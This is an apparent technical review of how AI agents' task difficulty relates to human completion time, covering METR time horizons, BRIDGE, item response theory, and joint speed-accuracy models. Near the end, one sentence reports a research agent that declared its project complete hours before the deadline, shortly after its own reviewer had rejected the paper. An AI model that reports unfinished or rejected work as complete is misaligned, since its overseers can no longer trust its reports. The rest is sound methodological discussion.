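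They consider human time predictive of difficulty where the conversion curve is at least as steep as a reference line along which human time accounts for half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite meets this standard overall, but not for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Comparability fails for the same reason, since doubling human time adds much less difficulty within that range than outside it.

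Both results come from one set of software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recall that METR found only a weak relation between human time and success when it examined questions about videos. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary computer programs through the screen, on tasks that were each timed by two annotators. Of the tasks rated hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents, compared with 57% of the medium tasks and 44% of the easy ones. Difficulty for agents therefore rises with human time, but many tasks that are easy for people are still hard for agents, which *OSWorld 2.0* attributes to the demands of seeing and interacting with a screen. Agents also took more steps on the tasks that people needed longer for. On these computer-use tasks, human time is a better guide to how much an agent has to do than to whether it will succeed.

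A conversion curve from METR's suite would therefore give misleading horizons for office work on a screen. Each new field needs its own human times, which are expensive to collect.

### BRIDGE and the attempt to predict human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, February 2026) proposed avoiding that expense by estimating human time from difficulty instead of the reverse. If difficulty and the logarithm of human time are linearly related, an analyst can estimate a new task's difficulty from agents' results and convert that into the time a person would need, without timing anyone.

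They combined METR's original 170 tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real software issues from GitHub), MLE-bench (machine learning competitions), GDPval (office tasks from 44 occupations) and Cybench (security puzzles). They fitted a two-parameter IRT model to all of them at once. Where METR had several runs of an agent on a task, they counted the task as solved if at least half of the runs succeeded. About half of the possible agent-task pairs had a result.

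METR's tasks then supplied the line:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in log human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26. Using this relationship, Liu and colleagues found that the best agents succeed half the time on tasks that take humans about two hours, and that this length doubles roughly every six months. They present the result as independent support for METR's trend.

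#### Two tests with real human times

Annotators had sorted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified into four ranges of human time. BRIDGE's predictions fell into the right range for 41.6% of the tasks.

| Annotated human time | Number of tasks | Predicted in the right range |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 18% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 21% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 67% |

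Assigning every task to the range from 15 minutes to 1 hour would be right 52% of the time, but it wouldn't distinguish longer tasks from shorter ones. BRIDGE does so to some extent, with a weighted kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the typical predicted time rises from one range to the next and that BRIDGE did better than the alternatives they tried, including asking GPT-5.2 for an estimate, which was right for 6.6% of the tasks. These results support a loose relation between how difficult these tasks are for agents and how long they take humans, but the method is a poor replacement for asking people.

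The result for Cybench looks much better, with 12 of 13 predictions within a factor of two of the recorded human time. But the sample is small, and the predictions accounted for only 45% of the variation between tasks. The researchers had also removed all tasks that no agent solved, since such failures show only that a task is too hard for the strongest agent. This was sensible, but it excluded the tasks for which a prediction would be most useful. Cybench also records the time of the first human solution, whereas METR averages the times of people who succeeded, so even a perfect match would compare two different kinds of human time.

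#### Why the agreement with METR is not independent

Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the straight line. They argue that if capability grows exponentially over time, an agent's ability on the IRT scale rises linearly. Difficulty is on the same scale as ability, so it must be linear in log human time.

The argument assumes that the length of the tasks agents can do grows exponentially, which is METR's finding, and that estimated ability rises linearly over time. Together these premises imply a linear relation between ability and log human time, at least over the range that agents have passed through. The researchers then use that relation to convert the steady rise in ability into exponential growth in task length, and present the growth as a confirmation, even though it was one of the premises. If ability had risen steadily while METR's horizons grew in some other way, the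 same reasoning would have produced a curved relation.

The R² of 0.81 is evidence for an approximate line on METR's tasks, and it does not depend on this derivation. The steady rise in ability across more benchmarks is also a separate finding. But the minutes all come from METR's human times. Only six of the AI systems had results on both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, and none had results on both METR's tasks and either GDPval or MLE-bench. The newest systems, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had no METR results in the data, so their position on METR's scale depends on a chain of comparisons through older systems and other benchmarks.

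The direction of the regression also matters. BRIDGE predicts log human time from difficulty, which is right for estimating how long a task takes. Calculating a time horizon requires the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, so the regression should predict difficulty from log human time, as Nguyen and Fithian do. The two regressions give the same line only if the points lie exactly on a line. With an R² of 0.81, each unit of difficulty multiplies human time by 2.26 in BRIDGE's regression and by about 2.7 in the reversed one.

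#### Difficulty with a new label

BRIDGE uses only a task's difficulty for agents to predict how long the task takes people. It raises 2.26 to the power of that difficulty and multiplies the result by a constant. Two tasks that agents find equally hard therefore always get the same predicted time, even if one takes people five minutes and the other takes them all day.

A long but easy task, such as the forty-step database upgrade, would get a prediction of minutes if agents did it reliably, while a task that people finish quickly but agents keep failing would get one of many hours. This may explain some of the odd values for SWE-bench Verified, where the predictions centre on 4 to 15 minutes but reach 64 hours, although annotators put only three tasks above 4 hours. For MLE-bench, Liu and colleagues predict that winning a medal in a competition mostly takes between 4 and 64 hours and that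 submitting a valid entry takes far less. That order is plausible, but they had no human times to check it against.

Researchers cannot use human times predicted from difficulty to test whether some tasks are harder or easier than their length suggests, because the predictions place every task on the fitted line. If a researcher filled in missing human times with these predictions and then plotted difficulty against time, the relation would be perfect for those tasks.

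#### The straight line and the flat stretch

BRIDGE fits a straight line to data in which Nguyen and Fithian later found a flat stretch. The two results are compatible as descriptions of the data, because METR's tasks run from about a second to many hours, and a line can account for 81% of the variation over such a range while being wrong in the middle. In held-out tests on METR's tasks and agents, a curved conversion predicted better than a straight one on every measure, though the tests did not include BRIDGE itself.

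The flat stretch of the curve is a bigger problem for predicting human time than a small error of fit. Tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes have about the same difficulty there, so no formula can recover their lengths from agents' results. A straight line predicts roughly the same time for all of them. The results on SWE-bench Verified fit this explanation, because 91% of its tasks take people less than an hour by the annotators' estimate, and the predictions often fail to separate the two lower ranges. They don't prove it, because those tasks may have a different conversion curve from METR's.

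### What the spread around the curve contains

A conversion curve gives only an average. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) measures how far METR's tasks lie from such a curve. Moss fits a straight line between log human time and difficulty, sees little curvature by eye, and expresses each task's distance from the line as a ratio of times. One standard deviation is a factor of 4.7, so a 10-minute task that is one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for agents as an ordinary 47-minute task. At two standard deviations, the factor is more than 20.

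A task can be far from the line because it is unusually hard or easy for its length, or because its listed human time is wrong. If METR lists a 2-hour task at 30 minutes, the task will look surprisingly hard for agents even if it is typical of 2-hour tasks. Agents' results and one human time per task aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, so the spread around the line isn't a reliable measure of how much difficulty varies among tasks of equal length.

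Averaged over METR's suite, random timing errors explain roughly a fifth of the spread, and removing them would lower the factor from 4.7 to about 4. In natural logarithms, a factor of 4.7 is a standard deviation of 1.55, or a variance of 2.4. By Barry's figures, the timing error has a variance of 0.30 for a task with two successes, about an eighth of the total, and 1.10 for an expert's estimate, nearly half.

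That leaves a lot of room for real differences, but the calculation is rough and covers only disagreement between people who succeeded. If all the baseliners on a task lacked a skill that specialists have, their times could agree and still be too long. This could affect a whole family of tasks, and the error would then appear in Model 2 as a family effect.

The spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length matters most for horizons at high success rates. Moss distinguishes a typical task of a given length from a random one. At a 50% success rate, both give the same horizon. At 80%, the horizon for random tasks is shorter because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes on typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's figure of about 15 minutes. Predicting how often an agent will succeed on the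 next task of a given length requires the horizon for random tasks, which is only as accurate as the estimate of the spread.

Barry, who had built a similar model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. In a comment on the essay, Barry suggests that Moss's spread is too wide because it treats estimated human times like measured ones. Only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had a measured time. Fitting separate spreads for tasks with measured times and tasks with estimated times would test this. If the tasks with estimated times lie much further from the curve, part of the distance comes from the estimates, although those tasks also tend to be longer and may differ in other ways.

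An analyst who judges the spread from a plot of estimated difficulties can make the opposite error and underestimate it. Model 2 estimates each task's difficulty by combining the agents' results with the difficulty that the curve predicts from the task's human time. If every agent solves a task, or none does, the results set only a limit on its difficulty, and the estimate moves towards the curve. Some points therefore lie close to the curve even though the agents' results provide little evidence that they belong there. The fitted standard deviations σ and τ are a better guide to the spread than the points.

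If the spread reflected real differences, some properties of the tasks should explain it. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such properties in 2026, using results from four agents, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5.4 inspected METR's longer tasks in their working environments and rated them on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent can check its score cheaply, whether the task resembles common training material and whether it requires new ideas. The essay then compared the ratings with how far the agents' success rates departed from METR's fitted curves. Only one property, whether known approaches are enough to solve the task, showed a significant relation, and it was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures.

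The essay's author still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than at others, and attributes the null result to the small range of tasks, crude yes-or-no ratings and imperfect human times. Errors in the human times would hide a relation between the ratings and tasks' departures from the conversion curve, because they add noise to those departures. The null result is therefore weak evidence that tasks of the same length are equally hard. With METR's present data, researchers can measure a wide spread around the curve but can't predict which tasks will be harder than their length suggests.

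## Models that estimate speed and accuracy together

*Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) uses two sums to distinguish a task's time intensity, the amount of work it demands, from its difficulty. Adding 58, 79, 375 and 229 takes longer than adding 375 and 229. But almost anyone who can do the shorter sum can also do the longer one, so the extra numbers make the task longer but not much harder.

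Nguyen and Fithian's conversion curve treats human time as a known property of each task, so only success is uncertain. Psychometricians have also developed models in which success and time are both uncertain outcomes of the same attempt. These models estimate difficulty from the successes and time intensity from the times, for the same people and tasks. The best known is the hierarchical model, which van der Linden (2007) published in *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items*. By then, computerized tests were recording how long people spent on each question.

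### The two levels of the hierarchical model

The data for each attempt include whether the person succeeded and how long it took. They must also identify who made the attempt, because the estimates depend on comparing the same people across tasks.

The lower level of the model describes a single attempt. Success follows an IRT model, such as the two-parameter model, in which the log-odds of success are a(θ − b), where θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is discrimination.

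The time T follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution:

ln T = time intensity − speed + error

This formula comes from the ordinary definition of speed as work divided by time. Time is then work divided by speed, so the logarithm of time is the logarithm of work minus the logarithm of speed. The error term covers whatever makes one attempt slower or faster than expected, and its spread can differ between tasks.

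The formula for time does not include ability, and the formula for success does not include speed. At this level, a person's speed is therefore unrelated to their chance of success, and so is a task's length to its difficulty.

At the upper level, ability and speed follow a joint normal distribution across people, and the analyst estimates the correlation between them. Difficulty, discrimination, time intensity and the spread of the error do too across tasks, so difficulty can correlate with time intensity. Length would be a perfect substitute for difficulty if that correlation were 1, and useless for predicting it if the correlation were 0.

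The analyst fixes the ability scale by setting the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. For speed, the analyst sets only the average to 0, because the unit comes from measured time. A person with a speed of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, takes half as long as the average person on every task. An ability of 0.69 means only that the person is 0.69 standard deviations above the average of the group tested.

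Van der Linden's 2005 report of the same title estimates all the unknowns together with a Gibbs sampler, which repeatedly draws random values for a few unknowns at a time. It begins with rough guesses. Each round draws new abilities that are plausible given the successes and the current values of everything else, then does the same for the task difficulties, speeds, time intensities, and finally the upper-level averages and correlations. After many rounds, the draws settle into a stable pattern. The average of the draws for a task's difficulty is its estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is. Analysts can replace either lower-level formula without changing the rest of the model. Van der Linden's version, for example, adds a chance of guessing the right answer.

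### A long, easy task and a short, hard one

Suppose two tasks each have a discrimination of 1. The first has a difficulty of −1 and takes a person of average speed a median of 240 minutes, so its time intensity is ln 240, or 5.48. The second has a difficulty of 2 and takes the same person a median of 10 minutes, so its time intensity is ln 10, or 2.30.

| Person | Long, easy task | Short, hard task |
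|---|---|---|
| Average ability and speed | 73% in 240 minutes | 12% in 10 minutes |
| Average ability, twice the average speed | 73% in 120 minutes | 12% in 5 minutes |
| Ability one unit higher, average speed | 88% in 240 minutes | 27% in 10 minutes |

Doubling the speed halves both times without changing the chances of success. Raising the ability increases those chances and leaves the times the same. The second row describes a different, faster person rather than the first person rushing.

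METR's formula cannot reproduce any of these rows. It predicts a higher chance of success on the 10-minute task than on the 240-minute task, whatever the respondent's horizon, unless the fitted slope is negative.

The hierarchical model also separates two sources of variation that METR's human times combine. Among successful attempts at the same METR task, the logarithms of the times have a standard deviation of about 0.78. Some of this spread comes from differences in baseliners' overall speed, and the rest is specific to the attempt. If baseliners' speeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 on the same log scale, the remaining error would have a standard deviation of about 0.6, because the variances add.

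If METR's harder tasks went to faster baseliners, estimating speeds separately would also correct for the bias that ErnestScribbler suspects. Suppose the only baseliner to complete the 240-minute task works twice as fast as average and needs 120 minutes. If that person's times on other tasks show the high speed, the model estimates the task's time intensity at close to 240 minutes rather than 120.

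### How closely difficulty follows time intensity in human tests

Van der Linden reports both upper-level correlations for four tests.

| Test | Difficulty and time intensity | Ability and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic test for US military recruits (ASVAB) | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Dutch as a foreign language | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| US accountancy exam (Uniform CPA) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Quantitative section of the GMAT, for business schools | −0.33 | −0.25 |

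Longer questions tended to be harder in three of the four tests and easier in the fourth, the GMAT. Squaring the correlations shows that time intensity accounted for 42% of the variation in difficulty in the arithmetic test and only 9% in the accountancy exam.

The figure was 83% for agents' success rates in METR's 2025 data, but METR's tasks span a much wider range of lengths. Questions in the accountancy exam took about a minute on average. The human tests are therefore more informative about tasks of broadly similar length than about METR's whole suite, and they measure difficulty for people rather than agents.

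*The Skilled, the Knowledgeable, and the Motivated* reports that students in several countries also spent more time on harder reading tasks on a computer. The coefficient of 0.39 is a regression weight, so it is not comparable with the correlations in the table.

A plot of scores against times can show a very different relationship from the upper-level correlations. In the arithmetic test, ability and speed were almost unrelated, yet more able people spent substantially more time on the test. The test was adaptive, meaning that a computer chose harder questions for people who were doing well. Those questions took longer, so more able people needed more time even though they weren't working more slowly.

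The upper level can make difficulty estimates misleading when there are few attempts per task, because it uses a task's time intensity to help estimate its difficulty. Suppose that difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.65 with time intensity. Knowing a task's time intensity then reduces the uncertainty about its difficulty to a standard deviation of 0.76. Four attempts by people of known ability, each with a 50% chance of success, would on their own give an estimate with a standard error of 1. The combined estimate gives more weight to the more precise source, so time intensity gets 63% of the weight and the four results get 37%. With 40 attempts, the results would get 85%.

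METR has only about four attempts per task, so a plot of the estimated difficulties against length would understate the spread, as such a plot can in Model 2 of Nguyen and Fithian. The estimated correlation is a better summary, but so few attempts would make it very uncertain.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People usually make more mistakes when they work faster. This speed-accuracy trade-off concerns one person working at different speeds, whereas the correlation between ability and speed in the hierarchical model compares different people. The two can have opposite signs, as in this invented example of a single task:

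| Person | At their own pace | Twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 88% in 60 minutes | 73% in 30 minutes |
| Weaker | 50% in 120 minutes | 27% in 60 minutes |

Both people do worse when they hurry, but when each works at their own pace, the faster person also succeeds more often. An analyst who saw only the own-pace column might conclude that working faster improves results.

Van der Linden describes a person's ability as a curve that gives the highest ability the person can reach at each speed. During a test, the person settles on one speed, and the hierarchical model estimates that speed and the ability that goes with it. A single sitting therefore provides only one point on each person's curve, and adding people or questions does not reveal the curve's slope.

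Comparing a person's fast and slow attempts within the sitting does not reveal the trade-off between speed and accuracy either, since an attempt may be slow because it is going badly. Researchers have to make the same people work at different speeds, for instance by setting different deadlines on comparable tasks. Van der Linden suggests that the hierarchical model could then estimate the trade-off if it used a distribution of one person's abilities and speeds instead of the distribution across people.

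METR asks its baseliners to finish as quickly as possible, so its human times and success rates apply to that pace. If METR had asked them to take as long as they needed to be sure of their work, they would probably have worked longer and failed less often, which would have made the same tasks look longer and easier.

The trade-off may also help explain why the correlation between ability and speed varies so much between tests. Van der Linden cites a science test, not in the table, with a correlation of −0.65. The suggested explanation is that more able people manage their time better, speeding up when the time limit is tight and slowing down when there is time to spare. This is plausible, but confirming it would take an experiment with different time limits.

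### When time still predicts success

The hierarchical model multiplies its two lower-level formulas to get the probability of a success in a given time. This is correct only under conditional independence, which means that once a person's ability and speed are known, the time they spend on a task gives no further information about whether they succeed. Van der Linden argues that conditional independence follows if the two formulas fit, because ability and speed then capture everything about the person that affects the outcome. Ability and speed must also stay constant during the test, so the model assumes no fatigue, learning or changes of strategy.

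The accountancy exam came close to meeting these conditions. Its questions appeared in random order, so researchers could check whether people sped up or slowed down. After adjusting for the questions themselves, they found that the average response time deviated most at the beginning of the exam, by 1.3 seconds. They also found statistically significant violations of conditional independence, but these shifted the time on a question by only about half a second on average. An exam of one-minute questions is weak evidence about a baseliner who works on one problem all day, because that person is much more likely to tire or try a new approach.

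Other tests show a clearer link between time and success, and its direction depends on the task. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* describes a study in which faster work was associated with failure on problem-solving tasks but with success on reading tasks. The usual explanation is that problem solving requires deliberate steps, which people skip when they hurry, whereas reading is largely automatic, so taking a long time suggests that the reader is struggling.

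The relation between speed and accuracy can also change direction within a single test. Krämer, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Replicability and Generalizability of the Time on Task Effect*, studied 2,640 applicants to German medical schools, who took three reasoning tests and a science test without a time limit. Faster answers were generally more accurate, but on harder questions and among less able people, slower answers were more accurate. The pattern was very similar in ten separate subsamples, though it carried over only moderately from one test to another. The applicants were practising for an admission test, and the researchers excluded about 40% of them, mostly because they had clicked through the questions in a few seconds without getting any right.

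Krämer and colleagues review earlier results that do not fit a simple contrast between problem solving and reading. More time was associated with more success on digital reading tasks across 19 countries, but time was generally a weak predictor of success in 29 datasets from different cognitive tests.

Many of these studies use the total time on a question, which also reflects how fast the person is and how much work the question demands. Conditional independence concerns only the time left over after accounting for both, which shows whether the attempt was slow for that person on that question. Krämer and colleagues describe two analyses that isolate this leftover time. In a low-stakes knowledge test, unusually slow answers tended to be wrong, especially on easy questions. In a high-stakes arithmetic test, they tended to be right, although less so on easy questions and for able people.

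Analysts can add this effect to the formula for success. Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026), in *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, review several such extensions. The simplest is:

ln(odds of success) = a(θ − b) + cz

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the logarithm of the time exceeds its expected value, and c is the effect to be estimated. Suppose an average person spends 480 minutes on the 240-minute task, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.6. Then z is 1.16, and the chance of success rises from 73% to 83% if c is 0.5 or falls to 60% if c is −0.5.

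A negative c does not mean that stopping earlier would have helped, because getting stuck both lengthens an attempt and makes failure more likely. On software tasks that take hours, some people probably spend an extra hour on testing and find the last bug, while others spend it on an approach that will never work. If these effects cancel out, c will be close to zero even though time matters in both cases.

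### Diffusion and signed-residual-time models

The hierarchical model does not specify how a person arrives at an answer. In *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* (2019), Marsman, Sigurdardóttir and colleagues compare this model with two others that connect time and success more directly.

The diffusion model describes a choice between two answers. Evidence accumulates with random ups and downs until it reaches the boundary for one of them. In the version for tests, the evidence drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate of θ − b. Setting the boundaries further apart makes answers slower but more reliable. If the evidence starts midway between the boundaries, the chance of success follows the two-parameter model exactly, with the distance between the boundaries as the discrimination. A single trait, ability, determines both success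 and time.

As a result, long tasks must also have high discriminations. When a respondent has an even chance of success, the average decision time is proportional to the square of the distance between the boundaries. A task that takes 24 times as long needs boundaries 4.9 times as far apart, so its discrimination is 4.9 times as high. METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so their discriminations would have to differ by a factor of 100. People would also take longest on tasks whose difficulty matches their ability and fail quickly at tasks far beyond it, which does not fit the baseliners who are still stuck after eight hours.

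The signed-residual-time model comes from a scoring rule for tests with a time limit on each question. The rule rewards speed but discourages guessing by adding the remaining time to the score for a correct answer and subtracting it for a wrong one. If the limit is 8 hours, a correct answer after 2 hours adds 6 points, a wrong answer after 2 hours subtracts 6, and a wrong answer after 7 hours subtracts 1.

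This model also has only one trait, and success again follows the two-parameter model, with the time limit as the discrimination. Time and success remain related among people of equal ability, so conditional independence does not hold. Later work made the model more flexible by letting analysts estimate the limits from the observed times and letting discriminations differ between tasks with the same limit. But the scoring rule would still suit METR's tasks badly. A baseliner who gives up after 2 hours would lose far more points than one who works for 7 hours and fails, even though quitting early is not a confident mistake.

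Majumdar and Bhaktha propose a newer diffusion model that removes the link between length and discrimination. The evidence is pulled towards a level set by a(θ − b), and each task has its own threshold for how much evidence a person needs before answering. A person can then have the same chance of success on two tasks that take different amounts of time. When they applied the model to mathematics questions from the 2018 round of PISA, the international school survey, they found that questions of similar difficulty had different time demands. The model predicted withheld answers nearly as accurately as the hierarchical model.

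Unlike the hierarchical model, it also predicts that early answers will be less accurate than late ones when a person's ability exceeds a question's difficulty, and more accurate when the question is too hard. Krämer and colleagues found roughly the opposite pattern. Their finding is not strictly comparable with the prediction, which applies to a person of fixed ability, but the conflict is a reason to be cautious about the model's account of how people answer.

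The hierarchical model is the most suitable of these for tasks that last hours. A diffusion model describes a single decision, but a person repairing a data pipeline makes hundreds and can run tests and correct mistakes along the way. The hierarchical model's lognormal formula works for any process whose completion times are roughly lognormal. However, the evidence for it comes from questions that take seconds or minutes.

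It also needs a change to handle failures. In a school test, a wrong answer has a time just as a right answer does, but a failure on a long task often gives only a minimum time. Survival analysis in its usual form can use such times only by assuming that everyone would finish eventually. Medical statisticians have a remedy for the similar problem that some patients will never relapse: they estimate the share of such patients along with the times. Applied to tasks, with p as the chance that the person is able to do the task at all and S(t) as the chance that an able person needs longer than t, the method gives:

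P(no success by time t) = (1 − p) + p × S(t)

The IRT formula would supply p, and the lognormal formula would supply S(t). For an average person on the 240-minute task, p is 73%. With an error of 0.6, 88% of those who can do the task need more than 2 hours, and 12% need more than 8 hours. If someone stops after 2 hours without success, there is a 70% chance that they would have finished with more time. After 8 hours, that chance is 25%. Failure is therefore mostly evidence about length at 2 hours and about difficulty at 8 hours. Like ordinary survival analysis, the calculation fails if people stop because they can tell that they will not finish.

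### Joint models fitted to AI systems

*Position* (2025), a paper on what theories of capability AI evaluation should rest on, includes van der Linden's time model among the candidates. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, went further and fitted a version of the hierarchical model to AI systems. In place of time, they used the length of the reasoning that a system writes before its answer, counted in tokens, the units of text that such systems process. (Whether tokens are the right measure of an agent's time is a separate question.)

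The study tested more than 80 openly available systems on 600 competition mathematics questions from four benchmarks. Most systems were tested with two kinds of prompt, and each pairing of system and prompt counted as a respondent, leaving 138 after exclusions. Success was modeled with item response theory (IRT), and the logarithm of reasoning length was modeled as depending on the question's demands and the system's speed, so a slow system is one that writes long reasoning.

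The correlation between ability and speed was strongly negative on all four benchmarks, meaning that more capable systems tended to reason at greater length. It was stronger on the harder benchmarks, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that harder questions need more computation. But the correlation compares different systems, so it does not show how much any one system would gain from longer reasoning. Developers who train systems to reason at length may also improve them in other ways.

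To test the joint model's predictions, the researchers combined the three harder benchmarks. They used data from 100 respondents to estimate the properties of 100 questions. They then estimated the abilities of the other 28 respondents from some of the questions and predicted whether those respondents would answer the rest correctly. The average gap between the predicted chance of a correct answer and the actual result, scored as 0 or 1, was 0.183 for the joint model and 0.269 for an IRT model without reasoning length. The joint model did better in all five splits of the questions.

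However, this measure favours overconfident predictions. If a respondent has a 73% chance of success, a forecast of 73% has an expected gap of 0.39, while a forecast of 100% has an expected gap of 0.27. Part of the improvement could therefore come from more extreme forecasts. The Brier score or the log score, which Nguyen and Fithian used for time horizons, would show whether it does.

Using reasoning length to estimate ability also changes what the estimate means. If ability and speed have a correlation of −0.8, as in the researchers' simulations, knowing a system's speed exactly reduces the variance of its ability from 1 to 0.36, even without its answers. On AIME25, the hardest benchmark, one Qwen system solved 15 of the 30 questions with about 5,200 tokens of reasoning on average. A second solved 14 with about 5,900, yet the joint model ranked the second system higher. Including reasoning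 length may help predict future answers, but a developer could raise a system's estimated ability by making it write more. Abilities estimated from successes alone would be safer for tracking AI progress.

The study offers little evidence on how length relates to difficulty, because Xu and colleagues did not estimate a correlation between the two across questions, as the full hierarchical model would. They found that typical reasoning length rose with the difficulty of the benchmark, except on AIME25. Their explanation is that many of the systems, which were fairly small, failed to produce valid reasoning there and gave short, wrong answers. They also note that some systems reason at length and still get hard questions wrong. Both patterns suggest that the length of an attempt depends on whether it is failing, which would violate conditional independence. The researchers also capped reasoning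 at 10,240 tokens, and their formula does not treat the length of a truncated attempt as a minimum.

No published model appears to estimate speed and accuracy together for agents on long tasks, or for AI systems and people jointly. The closest studies compare how long people and AI systems take on the same short questions. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between reasoning length and human time across seven kinds of reasoning task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) examined choices between competing explanations. People took longer on questions with more text, with a correlation of 0.67, so the study removed the effect of question length before comparing the two groups. Their times were still related, most clearly for GPT-OSS-120B.

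Other tasks show much weaker agreement. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), the highest correlation for any system was 0.25, and *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence on questions about invented words. These comparisons don't estimate difficulty separately, so a high correlation could mean that the same questions require more work from both people and models, or that both spend longer on questions they are likely to get wrong.

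## Agent speed, and whether length itself causes failure

Xu and colleagues measured an AI system's time by the number of tokens in its reasoning. For an agent that uses tools, there are at least three other possible measures: clock time, money spent, and the number of steps, where a step is one action, such as running a command, and its result. Changes unrelated to the task affect these four measures differently.

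| Measure | With faster hardware | With four attempts in parallel instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Tokens | Stay the same | Rise about fourfold |
| Steps | Stay the same | Rise about fourfold |
| Money | Depends on the hardware's price | Rises about fourfold |

*Timely Machine* (2026) points out that an agent's clock time is the time it spends generating text plus the time its tools take, so it isn't proportional to tokens. In *AIChipBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to design circuits that run AI language systems. One full check of a reference design took 162 minutes, so a 12-hour attempt had room for only four checks, however fast the agent wrote.

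An agent can even take longer on a task while costing less money. In *Beyond Compaction* (2026), keeping only about 50,000 tokens of a coding agent's history in context, rather than more than 120,000, cut costs by up to a factor of three with no measurable loss of accuracy. But tasks took up to twice as long, because the agent had to explore the same code again.

Token use often grows faster than the number of steps. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to a history that the agent rereads in full before the next step. The agent then reads 240,000 tokens over 15 steps and 930,000 over 30. *Proof of Time* (2026) reports faster-than-proportional growth of this kind when the limit on agents' messages was raised from 15 to 30 and 50. Rereading can use much less energy than processing new tokens, though. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) calculates that an energy estimate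 based on the nominal token count would be about 17 times too high.

Token prices are also a poor guide to the cost of a success. In *OpenRUA* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, the cost per successful task ranged from $11.20 to $93.30, and the system with the cheapest tokens was not the cheapest to use. Agents that use more tokens do not necessarily succeed more often, either. On the repair tasks of *SREGym* (2026), Codex used the most tokens but did worse than Claude Code, and a specialized agent came within six points of Claude Code with a small fraction of its tokens.

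An analyst could use any of these measures instead of human time in the lognormal time model. The resulting time intensity would describe the task and the agent's set-up together.

### Success as a curve over budget

Every test of an agent has a limit on time, tokens, steps or money, even if only in practice. When an agent fails because it reaches the limit, the failure shows only that it needed more than the limit allowed. The same is true when METR stops a human baseliner after eight hours.

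*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* reports that one system succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts to build a simulation with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, and in 32 of 62 with a limit of 230,000. Testing only at the lower limit would have made these tasks look almost impossible. The energy used per solved task fell by a factor of at least eight at the higher limit, because far fewer attempts failed. In four further runs, the instructions still gave the lower limit while the software enforced the higher one, and all four succeeded.

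A better report gives the share of attempts that have succeeded by each budget. The level where this curve flattens estimates the share of attempts that can succeed under that set-up, and how quickly the curve rises shows the agent's speed. A single score combines the two, so two agents can both score 50% even if one's curve has flattened and the other's is still rising.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured such curves for six systems released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each system made ten attempts at each task, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. When the history grew too long, a summary replaced its older parts. Systems could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts they received feedback on whether each answer was right.

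| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

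Some rows are stronger tests than others. The HealthBench budget rose more than 600-fold with almost no effect, so a shortage of tokens clearly wasn't limiting systems there. On TerminalBench, the budget rose by less than half, and all six systems were still improving at the limit. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between systems.

Newer systems usually reached higher success rates at large budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older ones could not and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests at a small fixed budget can understate progress. But they counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the system later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Scoring only the first or the last answer lowered the success rates on most benchmarks, and a user without an answer key would get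 success rates closer to those lower ones.

Researchers usually derive the whole curve from recorded runs by noting when each success occurred. As *OpenRUA* cautions, this is not the same as telling an agent to work within each budget, because an agent that knows it has ten minutes might choose a quicker method. A curve can also level off because the agent stopped trying before it had used its whole budget. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two research agents spent less than half of their budget for AI services, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper.

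Results also depend on how the agent spends its token budget, and the better method can change with the size of that budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared two methods on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. At 1,000 tokens, taking the best of several separate answers solved 80% of the tasks, while repeatedly revising one answer using feedback solved 58%. At 5,000 tokens, revising solved 93% and taking the best of several answers solved 78%.

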